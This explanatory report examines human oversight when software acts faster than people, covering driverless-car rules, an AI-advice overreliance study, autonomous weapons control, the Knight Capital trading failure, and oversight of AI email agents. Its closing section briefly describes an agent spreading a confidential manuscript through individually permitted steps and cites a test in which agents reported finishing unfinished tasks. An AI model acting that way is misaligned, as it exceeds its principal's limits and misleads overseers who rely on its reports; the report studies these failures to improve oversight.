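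In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 treaty and a parallel set of technical rules under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in the 1998 agreement decides how much of the rules to adopt.

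The new rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe relying more on manufacturers' safety management, on monitoring after cars go on sale, and on a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A safety case could account for the slowest drivers, which a fixed ten-second rule cannot do. But outsiders would find it harder to check than a ten-second wait, because judging the manufacturer's argument takes expertise and access to its data.

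### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, employs remote staff who can advise a car when it requests help, for example on how to get around a blocked lane. The software continues to drive and does not have to follow the advice.

If a remote worker needs ten seconds to check the camera images and reply, a taxi at 50 km/h will travel about 140 metres in that time. Remote staff are therefore of little use for preventing an imminent collision. They can help with a confusing situation if the car can safely slow down or stop while it waits. The arrangement then works like an approval gate, and a slow answer delays the car and the traffic behind it.

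This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat an unlit junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that Saturday, and that a surge in requests created a backlog, which delayed some cars and added to the congestion. A team large enough for an ordinary day had too little time for each request when so many traffic lights failed at once.

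The new UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, which summarises a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. The distinction matters because a delay of several seconds may be harmless when a remote worker is answering a question but would be dangerous when they are steering. Working papers on the rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, say a manufacturer could deal with instructions from an official directing traffic by using remote intervention or by letting the official drive the car.

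### Advice from AI when time is short

People can also veto a machine by rejecting its advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) studied whether it matters if people see the advice before or after forming their own judgement.

Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, based on symptoms and rules shown on the screen. The best medicine scored one point, a correct but inferior one scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60 percent of cases, an inferior one in 20 percent and a wrong one in 20 percent, so following it every time would have averaged 0.70 points per case. It gave a short explanation with each recommendation.

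In the main experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no AI advice, some saw the advice before answering, and others saw it after answering and could then change their answer. A further group got a random mixture. Participants under time pressure saw one clock counting down the session and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. They could continue after the 60 seconds ran out, but the numbers turned red.

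Overreliance here means the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

| Group | Score, no pressure | Score, under pressure | Seconds per puzzle, no pressure | Seconds per puzzle, under pressure | Overreliance, no pressure | Overreliance, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice before own answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
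| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Advice helped most when people were under time pressure. Those who saw it first scored 0.74, compared with 0.51 for those who got no advice. They were also 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who saw it afterwards, with no statistically significant difference in score.

But they also became much worse at rejecting poor advice, with overreliance rising by 18 percentage points. Roughly 40 in every 100 recommendations were poor, so they followed about seven more poor recommendations per 100 puzzles. The score hardly fell because following good advice saved time and half of the poor recommendations still earned half a point. An employer who looked only at average accuracy might miss this change, which would matter much more in a job where a single wrong approval could kill someone.

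An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, gave a less clear result. Overreliance on advice shown first was only slightly higher with the timers, and the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people who had worked under pressure kept working fast after the timers were removed. If the same happens in workplaces, giving hurried staff more time may not immediately make them more careful.

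People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed advice, the half of participants who overrelied most scored 55 percent on hard puzzles under pressure when they saw advice first, and 70 percent when they saw it afterwards. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. Software might therefore delay advice only for people who tend to overrely on it, although the study did not test such a system.

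Other experiments suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on when it occurs. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving people less time for their initial answer had no consistent effect on their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. In another experiment, by Rastogi and colleagues, people with more time followed the AI's suggestion less closely and used more of their own knowledge.

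Perhaps hurried people tend to stay with the first answer they encounter, whether it is the AI's or their own. This would explain why showing advice first increases overreliance under pressure, and why people with little time to reconsider keep their own answers. It does not explain why, in the experiment by van der Vegt and colleagues, hurried participants who searched the medical literature after answering were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

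It is uncertain how well the puzzle results apply to emergency medicine, one of the settings that motivated the study. Participants had everything they needed on the screen, the AI's explanations were easy to check, and nobody could be hurt. A doctor knows things the software doesn't, which could make bad advice easier to spot, but may have no quick way to check an explanation. The direction of the main effect seems more likely to hold in emergency medicine than its size.

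The results are even harder to apply to driving. Participants spent at least 40 seconds on a typical puzzle, long enough to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. A driver with 2.8 seconds to avoid a lorry does not have time for that, so designers cannot reduce overreliance in a car by asking the driver to decide first.

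## What does human control over weapons require when time is short, and when it is not?

The Delft group considered lethal autonomous weapons too serious for its framework and shared control of vehicles too urgent. Decisions about weapons can also be urgent, since a gun defending a ship against a missile has only seconds to fire. But officers may spend days planning an air strike, longer than many welfare offices spend on a claim.

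### Where the term came from

The campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper responding to a British government promise that its weapons would always be under human control. The group wanted the government to explain what that meant, and asked for control over each individual attack, not just over the weapon in general. Its early memos for diplomats set out requirements that amount to an approval gate for every attack. The people responsible must have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects, somebody must start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible must be accountable for the result.

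Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, a director of Article 36, developed the idea of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for delegates to the UN talks. They started from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control. They asked for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, accountability, and timely human judgement with the possibility of timely intervention. They also wanted control before, during and after a conflict. They set no fixed time limit for judgement or intervention, so the same requirement can apply to a ship's gun and to an air campaign.

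The US Defense Department had already chosen different wording in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites a 2018 government paper that calls the term flexible because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. On this reading, people must judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it by hand.

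The 2023 version does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks".

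In practice the two formulas may permit many of the same weapons. They differ mainly in who decides whether there is enough human involvement. Under the directive the Pentagon decides for itself, whereas Article 36 wanted an international standard that others could hold the Pentagon to.

### What happened to the wording at the UN

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has drafted possible rules. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version included a ban on using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December 2025, replaces the ban with a statement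 that context-appropriate judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, and does not use the word "meaningful".

WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that in March 2026 the United States delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that the new phrase would not protect civilians. Türkiye accepted the references to control but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

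Hardly anyone needs to dispute Türkiye's second point, because constant direct control is impossible for some weapons that navies have used for decades.

### A ship with seconds to spare

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away, and the ship's last defence is an automatic gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres. The missile will hit the ship in 83 seconds and will be within the gun's range for the last five. A sailor who needs ten seconds to assess one missile has plenty of time to approve firing. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second, it will hit the ship in 28 seconds and be within the gun's range for less than two. If four of these faster missiles arrive together, assessing them one after another would take 40 seconds, and they would hit the ship before the sailor had finished.

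Because an incoming missile leaves so little time, the crew of a ship with a Phalanx gun make most of their decisions in advance. They decide whether to switch the gun to automatic mode, which directions it may fire in, and what speed and course count as a threat. While it is operating, they can at most tell it to stop. In January 2024, CNN reported that a cruise missile fired from Yemen had come within a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers a mile in a little over five seconds.

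Automatic mode can also go wrong within seconds. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released to confuse an incoming missile. Some rounds hit the *Missouri*. The crew could not have cancelled individual rounds, but they could have kept the gun out of automatic mode while another American ship was in the line of fire.

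People with slightly more time don't necessarily do better. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. So the crew had a real choice, but waiting would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the system was wrong.

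### A strike planned for days

American air operations usually follow a planning cycle of about 72 hours. For a target known in advance, staff can compare several sources of intelligence, estimate how many civilians are nearby, take legal advice, and choose a weapon and time of day that reduce the danger. Someone can usually still cancel the strike shortly before release. Nearly everything that the framework for contestable AI requires of a careful internal review is possible here, but the decision subject takes no part because no army warns the person it intends to kill.

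More time creates a different problem, because facts can change between the decision and the strike. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon arrives. Even a careful assessment does not make a later strike lawful if nobody has checked the target since.

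Many drones in Ukraine fall between these two cases. The operator picks a target on a video screen, but jamming often cuts the radio link during the final approach. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that software that steers the drone through the final approach raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The operator still chooses the target but can't change that choice once the link is lost.

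| | Ship's gun against a missile | Drone that loses its link | Planned air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between identifying the target and hitting it | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Hours or days |
| What people can decide beforehand | Whether to use automatic mode, where, and against what | Which target to hit, and whether to attack at all | Whether the target is lawful, which weapon to use, and when |
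| What they can decide during the attack | Only to stop firing | Nothing after the link fails | Whether to postpone or cancel, until release |
| What they can do afterwards | Study the records and change the settings | Study any video that survives | Investigate, correct the intelligence and compensate |

### Limits on target, place, duration and scale

A person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) explains that sensors determine exactly what is struck, when and where, after people have made their decisions. The people who launch it can still decide what kinds of object it may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

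In 2021 the ICRC recommended legal limits of this kind, along with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and on those that target people. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS similarly lists restrictions on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements as ways to control a weapon's effects. Under this text, the weapon should also not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by itself, for instance through machine learning during the mission.

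An invented example shows how much such limits can achieve. A weapon searches for military radar vehicles, and its software mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target. Each hour, 0.2 civilian vehicles enter every square kilometre of the search area. Ignoring vehicles that were there from the start:

expected mistakes = vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of mistaking a vehicle

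If the weapon searches 100 square kilometres for six hours:

0.2 × 100 × 6 × 0.001 = 0.12, or roughly one mistake in every eight missions

If the commander confines it to 20 square kilometres for half an hour:

0.2 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.002, or one mistake in 500 missions

The software is no better in the second case, and nobody intervenes during either mission. The shorter search also keeps the commander's knowledge of the area at most half an hour old. A cap on the number of engagements hardly affects the chance of a first mistake, but it prevents a systematic error from destroying a whole convoy.

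The calculation depends on knowing how often the software makes mistakes, and the error rate measured in a test may not hold in a city. Limits on target type have a similar weakness, because the weapon relies on its own sensors to apply them. A rule that allowed the Patriot to attack only missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the system misidentified it as a missile.

The December text also leaves gaps. Under it, states "should" ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can deactivate might comply if it self-destructs after an hour, even if the operator saw a school bus in the first minute. By July 2026, the draft no longer limited these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC wanted this rule restored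 because, unlike a bus, a tank seldom becomes civilian while the weapon is on its way. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down".

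### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. They said it had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects and their homes as possible targets.

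About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. From then on, officers did not have to examine the underlying evidence for junior militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army often bombed these men at home at night, and officers described strikes on houses that the target had already left.

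The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. But the six sources described the same practice in detail, and a written duty to verify targets is not evidence of how long officers spent doing so.

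The officers attributed the 20-second pace to superiors who kept demanding more targets, much as a benefits agency might set a quota for its caseworkers. If the accounts are accurate, the officers were not rushing to stop an incoming missile. Israel's commanders did have reasons to move fast. The war had begun with a mass killing of Israeli citizens, militants change location, and some of those on the list may have been preparing attacks.

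Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, so 50 officers working eight hours a day would finish in half a day. At half an hour per name, the same officers would need a little over six weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list. Confirming that a target was male could remove women from the list but could not show whether a man was a civilian, which was the most important thing to check.

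Later reporting describes errors that only a slower check would find. In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had seen a machine confuse two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and the grip of a rocket launcher. In another case, the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 school students. The officer caught both mistakes, the first because he happened to be there. He worried that young colleagues under pressure to find targets would jump to conclusions. The military told the AP that analysts examine targets together with senior officers, and that AI makes intelligence work more accurate.

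By 2026, AI-assisted weapons had been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). WILPF linked the American objection to "human control" to reports that the US military used AI in its operations, including the one to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). None of these reports establishes how much time a person spent on each target.

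Systems like Lavender would probably fall outside the rules under discussion at the UN. The December 2025 text covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, whereas Lavender proposed names, an officer approved them and a pilot carried out the bombing. The July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which Article 36 welcomed, but the December text does not include that sentence. Even the July wording might not have covered a database like Lavender.

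### Oversight before, during and after use

In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for oversight before, during and after a weapon's deployment, rather than at a single moment of approval. The framework also divides oversight into three layers: the weapon itself (technical), the people who operate it (socio-technical) and the institutions that supervise them (governance). They used it to examine the Dutch armed forces' existing controls and found two main gaps in how those controls would apply to autonomous weapons.

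People should exercise most of their control over a ship's gun in the first period, when engineers test what it recognises, crews practise with it, and a commander decides when to allow automatic mode. They can do very little during the engagement, so the records are important afterwards. For a planned strike, all three periods offer real opportunities for control, and an army that uses only the last 20 seconds before approval gives up most of them. The grid helps identify where control is missing, but it doesn't specify how much is enough, and strong controls in one box don't make up for an empty one.

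Verdiesen and her colleagues define accountability as an obligation to explain one's actions to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. Their framework is therefore closer to contestability than tracking and tracing are, but the forum need not include the people the weapon harmed.

### What is left for the people harmed

Challenging a planned strike before it happens could save a life, and there might be time to do so, but the target rarely knows about the plan, whereas a benefits claimant gets a letter. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, sued for a chance to contest what he believed was a decision to kill him. He alleged that he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016 and that his own government had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge let his claim proceed in 2018 but dismissed it the next year because the government invoked state secrets. In *Kareem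 v. Haspel* (2021), an appeals court held that he could not sue because he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American and aimed at him.

After an attack, the law of war can require a state to pay compensation for violations, but governments normally bring these claims against each other. A lawful attack that kills civilians by mistake may create no duty to pay. American law bars claims against the government for injuries that arise from combat in wartime.

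Families may receive voluntary payments instead. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. An Air Force review found confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike. After journalists investigated, the Pentagon admitted the mistake and offered condolence payments, but punished nobody. People chose this target without an autonomous weapon, but the case shows how little the victims of any remote strike can demand.

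The December text of the GGE on LAWS would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may involve violations. It gives survivors no right to take part in an investigation, see its results or receive compensation. The July draft also called for these weapons to be traceable and explainable, which could at least preserve evidence of who set the limits and what the sensors detected. Investigators could use that evidence to get a setting changed or a list corrected before the next strike, though the survivors may never learn of it.

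### The arguments for speed and for binding limits

Armed forces that want autonomous weapons argue first that requiring human approval for every shot could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves if an enemy fires many fast missiles or jams the link to a drone. They also fear that a rival whose machines decide faster would win before their own officers could respond. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians by making weapons more accurate and letting them disable themselves when they miss. The United States and Russia consider existing humanitarian law sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint.

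Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law places duties on people and states but does not make clear who is responsible for a machine's decision. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that autonomously attack people would not pose a serious risk of violating the law. A soldier may surrender or be wounded after launch, and the weapon would have to recognise this within moments. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the same technology.

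These positions conflict less over ship defence than over weapons aimed at people. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles. A ship's close-in gun could therefore remain legal under its proposal, subject to limits on how the crew uses it. The argument from speed is strongest for such guns, and it does little to justify rushing through a list of human targets who are asleep at home. It has some force for drones in a jammed area, where a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could deprive an army of a weapon that works.

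### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's review conference began on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers the technology. Israel also opposed binding rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of these states could block the proposal.

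*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies confirm the main points. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

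The states agreed that the expert group should draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and they will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. He told AFP, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the process should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase the December draft had left out.

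Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But neither Russia nor the United States has joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind them only if they joined it.

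## What replaces human intervention when software acts faster than people can?

A ship's crew decides in advance what its automatic gun may fire at, because nobody could approve each shot in time. Stockbrokers have a similar problem with less at stake. Their software can send thousands of orders a second, so a person watching a screen can't stop it before it has sent a thousand wrong ones.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email and payment systems, pose a different problem. A person could check any one of an agent's actions, but checking them all would take so long that the agent would be of little use. In both settings, people exercise most of their control before or after the software acts.

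### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes how a software error cost the firm more than $460 million.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the function.

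When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In response to 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. After 45 minutes, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion worth of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion worth of others.

Staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, Knight's computers sent them 97 emails that referred to the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

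Technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight's staff had time to disconnect the servers, even though forty-five minutes may have been too short to find the cause. A kill switch, which stops all trading at once, reduces the time a person needs to intervene because they only have to see that something is badly wrong. Someone still has to notice the problem and have permission to use the switch, and each minute of hesitation cost Knight about $10 million on average.

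### Limits and pauses

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in which the unexplained positions appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, so on average they grew by:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate, an automatic limit would have taken effect within about a second.

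An SEC rule already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls of this kind. The controls must be designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an abnormal price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule. Managers can take weeks to choose the limits and can revise them later, while the software applies them in a fraction of a second. The limits need to be high enough to allow legitimate trades but low enough to stop large errors.

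Soon after the failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago listed measures that could have reduced Knight's losses, according to Markets Media. They were a kill switch and limits on a firm's losses, the positions it can build up during the day and the number of orders it can send in a given period.

Exchanges have trading limits of their own. MIAX (2022), an exchange operator, describes the "limit up-limit down" system as a response to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The system prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock normally pauses for five minutes.

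The trading pause gives people time to think. It is also fairly safe, because being unable to trade a stock for five minutes seldom does much harm. Stopping a car on the hard shoulder when its driver doesn't respond is similarly safe. A ship's gun cannot use the same solution, because an incoming missile would keep flying during the pause.

### Asking for a trade back

Some errors get past these limits, and US exchanges have a procedure for cancelling the resulting trades. Under IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, a broker that sent an order by mistake has 30 minutes after the trade to request a review. The exchange notifies the firm on the other side, and an official normally decides within 30 minutes of the complaint. Either firm then has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel, which usually rules the same day. The panel includes representatives of two other member firms with no connection to the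 parties. A firm that loses its appeal pays $500.

Nasdaq already had a 30-minute deadline for most complaints in 2000, according to *Notice to Members 00-10* from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. These deadlines are therefore not a recent response to faster computers. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* now lets officials accept some complaints about trades at extreme prices up to an hour after the trade.

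The official can decide quickly because the main test is arithmetic and nobody has to establish why the software failed. Outside regular trading hours, for example, a trade in a stock that costs between $25 and $50 can be cancelled only if its price was at least 10 percent away from a reference price, usually that of the last trade. If a broker's software mistakenly pays $46 for a $40 share before the market opens, the price is 15 percent above the reference and the official would normally cancel the trade. If it pays $43, the trade would normally stand, however obvious the mistake, because the difference is only 7.5 percent.

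Mistakes that affect many stocks are harder to reverse. If an error affects 20 or more within five minutes, both IEX's rule and FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* raise the threshold for cancelling trades to 30 percent. The firms on the other side may already have made further trades that depend on the first ones, so cancelling thousands could spread the damage. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, and the size of its loss shows that most of its trades stood.

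Since 2022, brokers have also been unable to challenge most trades made during regular hours, because the price bands are supposed to prevent extreme prices. Partly replacing the right to challenge with prevention seems reasonable for share prices, where a computer can check the limit exactly. It would be riskier for benefits, because an agency could not write a similar limit that catches every wrongly stopped payment.

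The procedure works because people can return money and shares, the records show who traded what and when, and there is a market price to compare with. Firms that monitor their trades constantly can also meet the deadlines, but a parent who opens the post in the evening would miss a 30-minute deadline.

It also protects different people from those contestability is meant to protect. The firm that sent the mistaken order has the right to request a review. The firm on the other side of the trade can supply information and appeal, but an investor whose correct order got a bad price because of somebody else's error has no right to a review under this rule. The SEC found that Knight's trading gave some other people worse prices. Exchange officials can review trades on their own initiative, but these investors cannot make them do so.

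### The secretary agent

Buying shares is a narrow task with clear numbers, but an agent that manages someone's correspondence has to make many kinds of judgement. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and declining unimportant requests.

If an agent handled 40 messages an hour for an academic who needed 45 seconds to check each one, she would spend half of every hour approving its work, and might as well answer many of the messages herself. She could instead review the results once a week, but some harm would already have happened. Suppose the agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full calendar, but most of the people it turns away that week are students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. By the time she notices,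 a student may have missed a deadline.

The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several colleagues. Each has a plausible reason to see it, but together the messages spread confidential work much further than she would allow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about cases like this, where an agent reaches a forbidden result through steps that are each allowed. A prompt that shows one step at a time can't reveal the forbidden result.

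### Setting an agenda and revising it

In Baum and colleagues' version of anticipatory oversight, the research leader sets her limits in a normative agenda. The agenda has four kinds of content, illustrated here with simple rules she might choose.

| Part of the agenda | What it covers | Possible rule for the secretary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and what comes first | Keep the calendar workable, but give students priority over journalists |
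| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Decline meetings, but never send unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | A supervisor has a duty to make time for her students |
| Escalation triggers | When to stop and ask a person | Ask before declining the same student twice in a month |

The considerations are distal reasons, the general commitments behind individual actions. They matter because no list of rules will cover every message. For example, the agent may have permission to decline unsolicited media requests, but it shouldn't decline one from a journalist who is also her long-standing collaborator.

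Escalation triggers bring back human intervention by creating an approval gate for the few messages that need one. The agent acts alone until a message meets a condition that its user has set, and then waits for her decision. She has to choose the conditions before she knows which messages will arrive, so the gate will miss some problems that she did not think of.

She therefore also inspects what the agent has done. She may never have written down that students come first, because it seemed obvious. A human assistant might have picked this up from working with her, but an agent can't be relied on to do so. When she sees that the agent has turned students away all week, she realises what she left out and revises the agenda. She might make some checks during the day and others months later, and people affected by the agent's work may contribute to them.

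Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the software. The person controlling an agent must be able to give it reasons as well as fixed rules, its records must let her compare its behaviour with the agenda, and her changes must take effect promptly and reliably. A million explanations would fail the second requirement if no human could read them. They argue that if software can't meet these requirements in a high-risk setting, people should wait before using it there. In their view, current agents do not appear to meet the requirements fully. They cite a test by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, so an inspection can't rely only on the agent's own summary.

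### Four ways for it to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, which differ in who has to answer for them.

| Failure | Example | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The research leader never says that students have priority | The research leader |
| Translation | She says so, but the software reduces it to a keyword filter that misses most students | The software's provider |
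| Compliance | The agent has the right instruction but does not follow it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's messages with the agenda | The research leader, or the provider if the records are unusable |

Several people can be fully answerable for the same harm. If the person instructing a software agent gives it incomplete instructions and the agent also ignores part of them, neither that person nor the agent's provider can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

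The classification also fits Knight quite well. Knight had set a $2 million limit but not built it into the system that sent orders, which was a failure of translation. Leaving the 97 emails unread was a failure of inspection.

Knight also illustrates the worry that written rules and regular reviews may create an illusion of control. Before the failure, its staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed an annual certificate about the controls after eight senior employees signed supporting certificates. According to the SEC, all of them believed that Knight was complying with the rule.

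Revision can be superficial too. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A better inspection would have included a test that deliberately exceeded a limit to see whether trading stopped.

### What users of AI agents do

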